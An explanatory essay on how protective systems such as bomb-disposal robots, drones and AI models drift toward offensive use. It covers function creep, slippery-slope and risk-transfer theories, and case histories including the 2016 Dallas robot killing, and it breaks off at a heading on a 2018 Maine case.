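# How protective robots, drones and AI systems come to be used for attack, and what institutions do about it

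## What it means for a protective system to drift toward offence

Police forces, armies and companies introduce many machines and programs to protect people. A bomb-disposal robot handles the device while the technician stays behind a wall. A surveillance drone watches the road ahead of a convoy. The maker of an AI model may sell it on terms that forbid military use. Some of these systems are later used in attacks. Police have used bomb robots to kill, and armed forces have fitted missiles to camera drones. A government sometimes decides on the change in public, but in other cases it is hard to find anyone who decided it.

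Drift is a change in what people use a system for, from protection toward attack, whether or not anyone formally decided on the change. Protective use aims to keep people from harm without attacking anyone, as in clearing a bomb or watching for danger. Offensive use applies force to people or property, or directly selects targets for force. A program that picks out buildings for a bomber to hit is therefore in offensive use, even though it applies no force itself.

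None of these terms implies that a change was right or wrong. Drift includes cases where a government arms a reconnaissance drone lawfully, after a public debate and for a good reason, such as that the drone can detect an ambush but cannot stop it. It also includes cases where a mechanic straps a grenade to the same drone on a bad night and nobody ever takes it off.

### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology have an older term for something close to this, function creep, which means the gradual extension of a technology beyond its original purpose. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, meaning what the system is supposed to do. The change is transformative because it alters the kind of thing the system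 does, and imperceptible because each step looks like a little more of the same. For Koops, creep differs from ordinary innovation because people have not acknowledged the change as transformative, and so have not debated it as they should have.

Drift is broader than creep because it includes sudden changes and openly decided ones, and it applies to robot arms as much as to databases. But it covers only changes toward offence. If a shop starts using its camera to time staff breaks, that is creep but not drift.

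Some systems do two jobs from the start. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) contrasts creep, in which a single function expands, with the coexistence of two functions whose balance shifts over time. The paper is about welfare offices, but the distinction also applies to protective systems. A patrol drone, for example, might warn villages of raids and also pass coordinates to the artillery. It could spend its first year mostly on warnings and its third mostly on coordinates, with nothing added to the aircraft.

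*Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute, argues that companies build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so creep is normal and treating it as an exception is misleading. It adds that whoever holds power gets to define the "purpose" from which a system then deviates. Much of this applies to hardware too, since a standard mounting rail on a robot is there for attaching things. A new use is therefore weak evidence that anything has gone wrong. Still, nobody can say what changed without some record of the first purpose, and Kornweitz's point about power is a good reason to ask who wrote that record.

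### Shooting down the drone, striking the launch site

Using a gun to shoot down an attacking drone is sensibly counted as protective, because the drone is itself the attack and nobody is aboard. On a strict reading, this use is offensive because it destroys property, but few people would talk that way. The classification becomes harder when the target is the place the drone was launched from.

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01 Counterair Operations* (2019), a manual on the fight for control of the air, classifies destroying incoming aircraft and missiles as "defensive counterair" and attacking airfields, launch sites and launchers as "offensive counterair". The Air Force also acknowledges that the categories may blur and that aircraft can shift from one to the other as conditions change, and it combines interception and strikes on launchers in a single approach called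 integrated air and missile defense. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-01* (2023) has since replaced the 2019 edition.

In *PM statement on Iran*, the British prime minister, Keir Starmer (2026), agreed to let American aircraft use British bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers, and called this a "specific and limited defensive purpose". His reason, given in the UK government's *Prime Minister's oral statement on Iran* (2026), was that nobody can shoot down every missile and drone after launch. The argument is strong and applies to any defended place, because an interceptor stops one shot while a strike on the launcher stops all the shots it had left.

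Lawyers disagree about whether self-defence against drones and missiles extends to striking the facilities behind them. The University of Birmingham commentary *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* accepts force against the drones and missiles themselves but argues that striking the missile facilities goes "plainly beyond" self-defence. In Just Security's *The United Kingdom's Use of Force Against Iran*, the answer depends more on the particular target. Hitting a launcher whose crew is preparing to fire is plainly defensive, while hitting a factory, storage depot or command post may serve both defence and offence. The justification also lapses once the attacks stop, so a government that gave its permission on the first day has to keep checking whether the reason still holds.

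Definitions of "active" and "passive" defence differ. Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) treats interception as passive and strikes at source as active, while the Air Force calls interception active and reserves "passive" for measures such as warning, camouflage and hardened shelters. Chatham House also points out that Iran could not tell which strikes from British bases were meant to protect the Gulf states and which belonged to the wider American campaign.

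*Prime Minister – Iran War* (Lewis, 2026) reproduces a House of Commons exchange in which the MP Julian Lewis asked Starmer whether an airstrike on a battery that kept targeting British bases would be offensive or defensive. Starmer answered that it was legal because it was collective self-defence, the right of states to help one another against an attack. This did not answer Lewis's question, since whether a strike is legal is separate from whether it is offensive. Under the definition used here, a strike on a launch site is offensive use because the system applies force to a place where people work, though the strike may still have a defensive reason and a sound legal basis. Someone who prefers to call it defensive can still agree that the system now does a different job.

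### Six things that can change

Drift rarely changes everything about a system at once, so it helps to look at six things separately. The first is the payload, meaning whatever a robot or drone carries.

| What changes | Protective starting point | After a move toward attack |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | A drone carries a camera | The drone carries a missile |
| Target | A gun fires at rockets in flight | The gun fires at the crew that launches them |
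| User | A bomb squad drives the robot | An assault team drives it |
| Place | Sensors watch the owner's side of a fence | The same sensors fly over a neighbour's towns |
| Legal authority | A unit acts on its right to protect itself | The unit acts on an order to strike listed sites |
| Human decision | A person approves each shot | Software shoots unless a person stops it |

Software has no literal payload. For an AI model, the closest equivalent is the data and tools that a customer connects to it. The extreme case in the last row is the autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

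Changes in a system's legal authority, or in how much of a decision humans make, can happen while its stated purpose stays the same and, unlike a new payload, may leave no outward sign. Markus Naarttijärvi, who traced decades of Swedish surveillance law, describes this in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022). Legislators grant a power with strict limits to make it acceptable. Later, officials find that the limits make the power less effective, and legislators loosen them. He calls these changes safeguard rollbacks and distinguishes them from function creep because the aim of the power remains largely the same. They draw less public interest than a new purpose would because they are intricate and legally technical.

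### An invented example

Suppose an air base is twenty kilometres from a border, and drones from across the border have begun hitting its fuel tanks. The defence ministry buys an interceptor, a small, fast drone that rams other drones. The contract states its purpose as "defence of the base against unmanned aircraft". The interceptor has a range of eight kilometres, an operator approves each launch, and the software ignores anything on the ground.

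The attackers learn the interceptor's range and circle just outside it, so the ministry orders a bigger battery. The interceptor can now fly forty kilometres and chases drones back over the border, so the place where it operates has changed. Ramming does little to larger drones, so engineers change the payload by adding a small explosive charge. Then raids start to come thirty drones at a time. One operator cannot approve thirty launches in two minutes, so a software update lets the interceptors launch on their own, and the operator, who used to approve each launch, can now only cancel it.

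Up to here every interceptor has hit a drone in the air. That spring the base's analysts work out that the raiding drones are launched from a few trucks. A charge that breaks a drone will also wreck a truck, so another update adds "launch vehicle" to the list of things the software may attack, a new kind of target with a driver in it. The commander relies at first on the rule that a unit may defend itself against an attack in progress. When the trucks begin to sit in depots between raids, that rule no longer covers strikes on them, and the ministry creates a new legal authority by issuing an order that permits strikes on the depots. A year later a new user, a border brigade in which nobody has seen the contract, borrows forty interceptors for its own advance.

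By the definitions above, the interceptor entered offensive use when it hit the first truck. The battery, the explosive charge and the cancel button made that strike possible, though each was a sensible response to a drone raid. An official who examined the system only when its payload changed would have seen a better way to bring down drones, and a review that waited for the new legal order would have come too late to protect the first driver. The government across the border might have stopped regarding the interceptor as defensive on the day it first flew overhead carrying explosives.

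### Four routes

The interceptor came to be used against the truck gradually, through a series of reasonable steps. This could have happened in other ways, but gradual extension is the one that fits Koops's definition of creep.

An operator improvising in an emergency can turn a defensive system to attack within minutes. During a raid, for example, she might see a truck launching drones and steer an interceptor into it by hand. She has no order to do this and no time to ask for one, so any review has to come afterwards, when people already know the result and, if it went well, approve of it.

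When a government openly changes its policy, it announces the new use before it begins. For example, a minister tells parliament that interceptors will strike launch sites, explains why interception alone is failing, and accepts a vote. Critics may still think the decision is wrong, but they know what it is and whom to blame for it.

Outsiders who seize or copy a protective system are not bound by its owner's rules. If a neighbouring army recovers a crashed interceptor, copies the airframe and sends back its own version with a heavier charge, no contract term or ministry order binds that army. Only measures that act on the object or the design, such as locks, export controls or a way to wipe the software, can have any effect.

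One route to drift often leads into another. For example, a practice can spread informally until lawmakers approve it. Bøge and Lauritsen (2017), in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, studied the Danish police DNA database, which parliament set up for a short list of serious crimes. In 2000 the police on the island of Bornholm, who had a burglary problem, noticed that the law let them store unidentified traces from any crime scene. Other districts took up the practice, and by 2004 unidentified profiles from burglaries greatly outnumbered everything else in the database. In 2005 parliament widened the law to cover what the police were already doing.

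Drift can also happen through a series of open decisions. In Naarttijärvi's account, a Swedish committee in 1989 rejected wider preventive surveillance as incompatible with the rule of law. When the government proposed such powers in 2007, it cited an old and very narrow law on foreigners awaiting deportation as evidence that they were not unprecedented.

### Three questions to ask of every case

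Drift is easier to recognise if the system's first purpose was written down in specific terms. "Defence of the base against unmanned aircraft" plainly excludes a truck, while "force protection" would have covered every step in the example. European data-protection law also relies on stated purposes, requiring organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". Kornweitz describes two weaknesses of this rule in practice. It is not always clear which new purposes are incompatible with the old one, and security agencies have mandates broad enough to override the rule.

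The table of six is a checklist for identifying what changed in a system. Naming only the payload is usually incomplete. When the only reported change is a software update, the target and the human share of the decision deserve a second look.

It matters who approves a new use and whether they are the same people who wanted it. It also matters whether a superior, a legislature, the vendor or the public is notified, and whether that happens before or after the new use begins. In 2012 Sweden let its law-enforcement agencies authorise their own access to communications records, and it moved that power to prosecutors only in 2019, as a result of a European court judgment. Koops similarly argues that anyone running a system that has expanded beyond its original purpose should defend the new use as consistent with the system's proper job, and soften it where people have good grounds to object.

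### The selection problem

The evidence on drift consists largely of cases that somebody noticed. Systems that drifted attract reporters, lawsuits and scholars, while a robot that clears bombs for fifteen years and is then scrapped leaves little record. The term "function creep" adds to this selection bias because it is, as Koops remarks, a pejorative, which authors use when something seems to have gone wrong.

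Studying only the cases that drifted can be badly misleading. Suppose 1,000 police departments own a certain robot, and 800 of them have never written down what it is for. Eight of those 800 come to use it for attack, as do two of the 200 that have a written purpose. The rate is one per cent in both groups, so the written purpose made no difference. But someone who read only the histories of the ten departments that drifted would see that eight had no written purpose, and could easily conclude that lacking one leads to drift.

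Some systems drift without outsiders finding out, because the use is secret or each step is too small to report. An open policy change leaves a record in votes and press releases, and a copied drone leaves wreckage, but gradually extending a system's use leaves very little evidence. This kind of drift is therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest, though nobody can say by how much.

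One well-documented case history can still prove that something can happen and show the order in which it happened, who knew and which safeguard failed to stop it. It cannot show how often this happens, and it is poor evidence that a safeguard works, because the occasions when one worked are the least likely to be documented. A partial remedy is to follow one system through the episodes where change stalled as well as those where it went ahead. Bøge and Lauritsen did this with a plan to link DNA databases across the European Union. Governments intended the network to be running by August 2011, but five years later it was only partly working because of incompatible software, differing DNA profiles and a lack of political majorities. Bøge and Lauritsen conclude that creep depends on people taking it up and keeping their partners in line, and that it stops when they cannot. Where the records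 exist, a better remedy is to list everything an institution owns and count how many items changed use.

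## Theories of why protective systems come to be used for attack

The air base's interceptor went from ramming drones to wrecking trucks without anyone setting out to build a weapon against drivers. Scholars have several explanations for such changes, though most of them were studying other subjects, such as arms races, gun registration or the space shuttle. The explanations are compatible, but they point to different causes and so different remedies.

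### One machine, two uses

Many protective systems could be used for attack from the start. A robot strong enough to carry a bomb out of a building can also carry one in, so the shift to attack may require only a situation that prompts someone to use it that way.

International relations scholars reached this point through the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself alarm its neighbours, who then arm themselves. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and nobody can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. A purely defensive weapon would keep intruders out without being able to enter their land. A fort comes close to this, but most mobile weapons do not. Egypt could attack Israel in 1973 only because anti-aircraft missiles, which seem as defensive as a weapon can be, covered its advancing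 troops.

By this test, the air base's first interceptor was almost as defensive as a fort, because it could not reach the border. The bigger battery did more to make it offensive than the explosive charge did. Drift toward attack should therefore occur mostly in systems with spare range and carrying capacity.

Jack Levy objected in 1984 that scholars had given the balance between offence and defence too many meanings for it to be of much use. Some meant the ease of taking territory, others the relative cost of attacking and defending, or the advantage of striking first. A bomb-disposal robot, for example, cannot take territory, but it can put an explosive beside a person in a locked room. It is therefore safer to judge a system by how people are using it than by its type.

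*The GPT Dilemma* (2024) applies Jervis's argument to general-purpose AI models and points out that one has to tell civilian from military use before one can tell offence from defence. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats an AI system's offensive or defensive orientation as depending on both its capabilities and its setting, including regulation and international tension.

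Sometimes the setting changes in a way that justifies the new use. Suppose a raiding drone costs 1 unit, an interceptor costs 3, and a truck can launch twenty drones. Intercepting all twenty costs 60 units, while a strike on the truck might cost 5. A state that wants only to keep what it has can reasonably choose the strike, because pure defence has become too expensive. Dual use makes that choice possible but does little to explain when anyone will make it, since two police departments may own the same robot and only one of them may arm it.

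### How one purchase makes the next step cheaper

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the law professor Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as a case where decision A, which you may like, makes it materially more likely that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. This can happen even when A and B are easy to tell apart, because the risk depends on whether other people will stop where you would.

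One of his mechanisms is that an earlier decision lowers the cost of a later one. Suppose a city values an armed robot at 3 and declines to buy one because the price is 10. It later buys the same robot for bomb disposal, a use it values at 12. Arming the robot then costs only 1, so the city agrees to it, even though its valuation of an armed robot hasn't changed.

Now add a council member who also values bomb disposal at 12 but thinks an armed robot would do harm worth 5.

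| Outcome | The city | The council member |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 0 | 0 |
| Robot for bombs only | 12 − 10 = 2 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
| Robot for bombs, later armed | 12 − 10 + 3 − 1 = 4 | 12 − 10 − 5 − 1 = −4 |

She would vote for the robot if she were sure it would stay unarmed. But if she thinks there is a probability *p* that the city will arm it, the purchase is worth 2 − 6*p* to her, which is negative when *p* is above one third. Above that point, she votes against a bomb robot that she wants. If the council votes with her, the city saves 10 but gives up protection worth 12, and a technician in a padded suit has to approach the next suspicious package.

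Volokh calls this loss, in which a good first step fails because swing voters fear the second, the slippery slope inefficiency. It is a serious objection to opposing protective tools on principle, but also an argument for limits on arming, since a limit that the council member trusts would win her vote. A binding ban on arming would win it if the ban brought her estimate of *p* below a third. A robot without a firing circuit would also win it if adding one later cost 4 instead of 1, because the city would not pay 4 for something it values at 3. Volokh similarly suggests that a city could buy street cameras that are incompatible with face recognition.

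His camera example also shows how the mechanism works through votes. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition or permanent archives, and 60 per cent want cameras with both. Three in ten of those who want cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for the full system would get 42 per cent and fail, but plain cameras get 56 per cent and pass. Once the cameras are installed and paid for, adding face recognition gets 60 per cent. If the voters who wanted only plain cameras had foreseen this and voted no, plain cameras would also have got 42 per cent and failed.

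A first step can make later steps easier as well as less expensive. Volokh tells decision-makers to ask what information, tools, experience and legal power that step will give the government. A squad that has driven a robot for five years already has much of the training it would need to operate an armed one.

### Changed minds and unnoticed steps

A first step can also change what people think is right. Few voters have a settled view on police robots, and they can sensibly treat an existing policy as some evidence that it is sound. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. He cites a survey by Paul Sniderman and Thomas Piazza in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when the interviewer mentioned that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be strongest where the subject looks technical, the public trusts the institution and few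 people have firm opinions. Military technology often meets all three conditions.

The reasons officials give for adopting a protective system also matter. Rizzo and Whitman point out in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that an action in law and policy usually needs a justification, so a slippery slope can arise from the arguments for an action as well as from the action itself. "Send a machine so that no officer has to go in" is an excellent reason to buy a bomb robot, but it is just as good a reason to send the robot in with a weapon. A council that accepts the reason in that general form has also accepted an argument for arming the robot, without meaning to.

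Small steps also escape attention. People have limited time for policy, and reporters prefer new stories to further instalments of old ones. Someone who objects to a small change, such as adding a mounting bracket, looks unreasonable. Volokh expects this tolerance of small changes to favour the side that cares more, and to favour changes that respected institutions back. In police and military matters, the side that wants the equipment will often have these advantages.

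Volokh accepts, however, that many slippery slopes stop partway. Gun registration might rouse gun owners to block every later control, and a badly run trial can turn voters against the larger scheme. A society that refused every first step that might lead to something worse could not even have a police force, since an unarmed force may lead to an armed one and an armed one to a police state. Critics add that if the public can say no today, it can say no tomorrow. Volokh answers that the people deciding tomorrow may want something different from the people deciding today, which is the council member's position.

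The theory's weakness is its evidence. Volokh wanted to include case histories but gave up on them because it is so hard to know whether a later decision would have happened without an earlier one. He instead describes plausible routes from one to the other, supported mostly by hypothetical examples.

### Force without exposure

Leaders who send soldiers to fight may have to answer for their deaths. The theory of risk transfer holds that when machines or distance keep soldiers out of danger, leaders approve force more readily, and the danger falls on people in the places attacked. The term comes from the sociologist Martin Shaw. *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq* compares the casualties of the Western campaigns in the Gulf, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and describes a "militarism of small massacres", in which civilians die in many incidents rather than in deliberate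 mass bombing. Shaw grants that these wars come closer to the traditional standards of a just war than the bombing of cities did.

Suppose a government approves an operation when its benefit exceeds the expected losses to its own side plus the expected harm to others, but counts harm to others at only 0.3 of its full weight. Let the benefit be 4, the losses to its own side 5 and the harm to others 6. For a raid by soldiers, the total is 5 + 1.8 = 6.8, so the government declines. For a strike by an uncrewed aircraft, there are no losses to its own side and the total is 1.8, so it approves. If it counted the harm to others in full, it would refuse both.

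Distance can also hide the harm. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that reporters and civilian overseers find it harder to learn what happened on a battlefield with fewer soldiers. Indirect deaths are even easier to disown. E-International Relations' *The Legitimacy of War Today* puts direct civilian deaths in the 1991 Gulf War as low as 3,000, and deaths from disease and repression afterwards at perhaps a hundred thousand or more. The later deaths did the American-led coalition less political damage because it was less directly responsible for them.

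Bomb squads use robots to move risk from people to machines, which is uncontroversial. Distance may also reduce the use of force, because an officer watching through a robot's camera is in no danger and can wait, while an officer in the doorway may have to fire first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out a stronger version of this argument, that restricting autonomous weapons is itself morally doubtful if they would kill fewer innocent people than soldiers do.

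Suppose the uncrewed aircraft in the example is more precise and cuts the harm per operation from 6 to 2. Someone who counted everyone equally would now approve the strike. But if forty strikes replace ten raids, total harm rises from 60 to 80. Whether precision saves lives overall depends on how many more operations it leads to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* also reports studies suggesting that countries start conflicts more readily when they can send autonomous systems, though the evidence comes more from experiments and war games than from actual wars.

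### Rivals

A company may dislike a use of its product and still permit it, because a competitor would take the contract if it refused. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) describes this as a collective action problem, in which every firm would do better if all held back, but each has reason not to.

Suppose two vendors are each asked to drop a ban on military use. The contract is worth 10, split equally if both sign, and each firm values preventing the military use at 7. If both refuse, each has 7. If only one signs, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both sign, each gets 5. Each firm does better by signing whatever the other does, so both sign and end up worse off than if both had refused.

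Military buyers can turn to another supplier when one refuses a use. In July 2025, the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI at the same time, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Anthropic continued to refuse to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons under any contract. Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) reports that OpenAI then signed a new contract with the Pentagon.

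States face the same pressure from one another, and it seems to be strongest for whoever is behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a simulated race chose the unsafe option more often when they were trailing, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. Participants in an experiment choosing how carefully to develop a technology are in a quite different position from a ministry deciding whether to arm a drone.

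Competition does not necessarily weaken limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that liability, coordination and the rewards of reliability can all change the outcome. If loyal staff and trusting customers add 6 to each vendor's payoff from refusing in the example, refusing is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 13 rather than 10 if the rival refuses, and 6 rather than 5 if the rival signs. Vendor rivalry can also benefit the public. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which hurts sellers and helps buyers. Similarly, an officer who believes that the software will save his soldiers sees a vendor's refusal as harming the buyer.

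### Normalisation of deviance

Careful insiders can also bring about a new use through a series of approvals. Sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through rubber seals in a booster rocket. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that the booster's engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F that morning. Vaughan expected to find managers breaking rules, but she found that NASA, the American space agency, had followed its procedures throughout.

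NASA's procedure for handling damage to the shuttle's seals was itself the problem. Engineers found damage, reported it, studied it, made a repair, and officially accepted the remaining risk. After the shuttle flew and returned, the next review compared any new damage with what had been accepted last time, so the standard moved a little with each flight and nobody noticed how far it had gone. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'," she wrote, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. After NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003, investigators reached much the same findings.

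Limits can drift when each request is compared with the last flight rather than the original limit. If a camera drone is allowed to fly 2 kilometres past a border fence, and each month the commander approves a flight one tenth deeper because the last one came home safely, the drone will be flying 5.2 kilometres past the fence after ten months. An inspector who allowed no more than a quarter above the original 2 kilometres would have stopped the third increase.

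In Volokh's account, small changes get through because voters pay little attention to them. Vaughan's engineers examined every change closely and still approved it, so more reviews will not help if each one starts from the last approval. The shuttle comparison is limited because everyone at NASA wanted the seals to hold, and the seals eventually failed in public. When an armed robot does what its operators hoped, they may see a success where critics see the loss of a limit on its use, and no public failure settles the disagreement. The expanded use may also be a justified response to experience. Safe flights are evidence that a drone is safe, but they don't show whether it should be flying there at all.

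### Observations that would separate the explanations

Most of these theories can explain any single case of drift, so it helps to know what each one predicts that the others don't.

| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Dual use | Arming follows range, strength and carrying capacity, whoever owns the system |
| Lower cost | Owners who refused to buy an armed system accept a cheap conversion, and refuse an expensive one |
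| Changed attitudes | Approval of arming rises after the first purchase even where conversion costs stay high |
| Tolerance of small steps | People accept the end result in stages but reject it as a single proposal |
| Risk transfer | Operators use more force once they are out of danger, against the same threat |
| Competition | A change follows a rival's move or the prospect of losing a contract |
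| Normalisation of deviance | Internal papers compare each new use with the last one, and not with the original purpose |
| Changed threat | The new use begins when the threat grows and ends when it recedes |

The last row gives a way to test the claim that a new use is a response to events. If the strikes on trucks continue after the raids stop, the raids were not the whole reason for them. Even then, the minister may not have changed her mind, since keeping a capability costs little once somebody has paid for it.

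Timing and price are easiest to observe from outside. The only good evidence of normalisation is in internal papers, which are the hardest source to get. Causes can also combine. For example, when a vendor gives away a weapon mount because of pressure from a rival, competition lowers the price of arming.

One way to separate cost from attitude is to suppose that the city's robot wears out after fifteen years, and that by then the state police handle all the bombs. The city must again decide whether to buy an armed robot for 10. If only the costs had changed, it would still value one at 3 and would not buy it, so a purchase would mean that the years of owning one had changed what the city wants.

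## Case histories of bomb-disposal robots used to kill

The imaginary city in the last section would not buy an armed robot at full price but would arm one it already owned. For years, many police departments have owned robots they could arm, because their bomb squads keep both robots and explosives. In a widely reported case in Dallas in 2016, police killed a man with explosives carried by a robot. Soldiers had already done much the same in Iraq, and armies in Ukraine now send robots with machine guns to the front.

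### Northern Ireland and Iraq

The British Army began using the Wheelbarrow, one of the first bomb-disposal robots, in Northern Ireland in 1972. It let an operator inspect and disable a bomb from a distance. Lieutenant Colonel Andy Stevens of the UK Defence Academy told Shephard Media (2011) that one British principle was to "always put a robot into harm's way". American police started using robots later. A bomb technician quoted in Police Magazine's *Why I Joined the Bomb Squad* said he started out in the 1970s with pliers, a knife, a roll of duct tape and, with luck, a flak jacket.

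Armies used remote control to send explosives toward people before they used it to deal with bombs. Papers Past's *Purchase of robots 'insurance premium'*, a New Zealand newspaper article of 1978, compares the Wheelbarrow bomb-disposal robot with the Goliath, a miniature German tank of the Second World War that crawled up to Allied armour and blew it up. The likeness shows how hard it is to tell such a machine's purpose from its shape, though it does not prove that anyone copied the design.

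Bomb disposal also involves explosives. The British Army's *Engineering Equipment* describes a smaller robot, Dragon Runner, that can place small charges to disrupt a suspect device. Pete Blair, a criminal justice professor at Texas State University, said in The Texas Tribune's *Police Use of Robot to Kill Dallas Suspect Unprecedented, Experts Say* (2016) that police robots sometimes place charges beside locked doors. A bomb squad therefore has the robot, explosives and trained operators before anyone considers using them against a person.

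American troops in Iraq used small robots to look for roadside bombs. In the mid-2000s, some soldiers attached a mine to one and drove it down an alley to kill an insurgent, so that none of them had to enter it. Peter Singer, who writes about military technology, described the episode to the Bangor Daily News (2018). He also told Halcli and Frazee, for *Robot-delivered lethal explosive in Dallas police standoff was a first, experts say* (2016), that the military had used robots armed with bombs at checkpoints.

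Most of what the public knows about these improvisations comes from Singer. CBS News' *Using Robot To Kill Dallas Police Shooting Suspect Likely A First* (2016) traces his account to a soldier he spoke to while researching a book. The practice was real, but nobody outside the army can say how many squads did it or whether any officer approved it. Soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters, so a new method probably gave nobody a reason to open an inquiry.

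The U.S. Army also tried arming a robot openly. SWORDS was a version of the Talon, a tracked bomb-disposal robot, fitted with a machine gun that a soldier fired by remote control. After several years of testing, the Army sent three to Iraq in 2007. It never fired them in combat and did not go on to buy a fleet. Soldiers had therefore killed with an improvised weapon but not with the approved one. One plausible reason is that a formal programme needs approval from many people, any of whom can hesitate, whereas a squad outside an alley only has to agree among itself.

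Many of the unarmed robots later went to the police through the Pentagon's 1033 programme, which gives surplus military equipment to law-enforcement agencies. In *Law Enforcement Robots Datasheet*, Gettinger and Holland Michel (2016) found 987 robots that agencies had received through the programme and were still using. Of these, 433 were MARCbots, small robots developed to deal with roadside bombs in Iraq.

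### Dallas, 7 and 8 July 2016

About 800 people marched through downtown Dallas on the evening of 7 July to protest against police killings of Black men in two other cities. Around nine o'clock, Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran who had served in Afghanistan, opened fire. He killed five police officers and wounded nine others and two civilians, then retreated, still shooting, to the second floor of a community college building.

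Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush* (2026) gives the account of the negotiator, Larry Gordon. He stood in a hallway about thirty feet from Johnson, with drywall between them, and kept moving so Johnson could not aim at his voice. They talked for four hours. Johnson said he was angry with white officers for killing Black men. When Gordon offered him a chance to tell his story to television crews, Johnson answered that the talking was over.

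The police chief, David Brown, had told his officers to find a plan that would put no more of them in danger. They proposed sending in the bomb robot with an explosive. In DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016), Brown says they improvised the idea "in about 15, 20 minutes". He asked how much explosive they would use, told them not to bring the building down and, by his own account, gave no further guidance. That instruction also protected two students who were hiding in the building. Gordon kept Johnson talking while the robot moved into position, and the blast killed Johnson.

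"We saw no other option but to use our bomb robot," Brown told reporters the next morning, adding that the alternatives would have exposed officers to "grave danger". Johnson had also said that the police would find explosives. Gordon still thinks Brown was right, because Johnson sounded resolved and might have charged the officers again.

The department seems not to have planned for this. MuckRock's *Dallas Police release training materials regarding its now infamous bomb robot* found nothing about arming the robot in twelve pages of training documents. However, according to 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016), a source at the federal firearms and explosives agency told ABC News that people had practised the method but never used it in the field. The Dallas officers may have come up with the idea that night or already known about it.

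### The rule that applied

The Dallas police had no special rule for killing with a robot, so they relied on the general rule for deadly force, which varies little between departments. As a contributor to the Future of Life Institute summarises it, officers may use lethal force only if they reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury to themselves or the public. The contributor thinks the Dallas police met this standard, and that it should be the same whether an officer applies the force in person or from a distance.

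The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which often opposes the police in court, largely accepted this. One of its lawyers told Gawker, in *The Dallas Police Department Was Completely Winging It*, that once officers have lawfully decided to kill, it would make no sense to require them to do it in person at greater risk to themselves. He wanted the police to use robots this way only in extraordinary situations, and thought Dallas was one. Blair compared the robot with a police sniper, who is responsible for the shot while the commander is responsible for the order.

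The sniper comparison settles who is accountable, but it helps less in judging whether the killing was necessary, which depends on what else the police could have done. A sniper needs a line of sight to the target and usually shoots at someone who could shoot back. Johnson was behind a corner, and the police had surrounded him. They could have waited longer, but he might have rushed the hallway. The case for killing him rests on that risk, and Gordon was better placed than most to judge it.

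More than a year later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The prosecutor explained in CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* that a grand jury must examine every police shooting. The death therefore triggered the review, and the jurors had to consider whether the officers had committed a crime, not whether the department should ever use its robot this way again.

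### Criticism and the police reply

The Congressional Research Service's *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles* collected objections within weeks of the Dallas killing. One expert argued that force becomes easier to use as officers get further from it and its consequences, which is the risk-transfer theory applied to policing. Another pointed out that police officers' duty to protect the public extends to some people who do bad things. Police officials also worried that other departments would do the same.

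A writer in the libertarian magazine *Reason* (2020) made the most sweeping criticism. The writer supports robots for bomb disposal but predicts that police will move from defensive to offensive use unless the law forbids it, and wants a ban on machines using force against people. *Policing Police Robots*, by the law professor Elizabeth Joh, calls for rules on the robots' design and use before more problems arise. Ryan Calo, who studies robotics law, was less alarmed. He told WGBH (2016) that the time to worry was when robots appeared in traffic stops, but he also wanted a policy so officers would know what they may do.

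Time quotes Brown refusing to "give any quarter" to critics who question such decisions from somewhere comfortable and safe. He said that Johnson would have hurt more officers, and that "this wasn't an ethical dilemma for me". With five officers dead and the gunman still armed, that is a strong defence of his choice, but it does not explain why he had to make it without a policy. Currie Myers, a retired Kansas sheriff who thought the use of the robot reasonable, told The Texas Tribune that departments now needed guidelines.

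Keeping officers at a distance can also help them avoid killing. In 2015 police in San Jose used a bomb robot to bring a phone and a pizza to an armed man on a freeway overpass, and eventually talked him out of suicide. A rule that kept bomb robots away from all armed people would have ruled out this use.

### Dixmont, Maine, 2018

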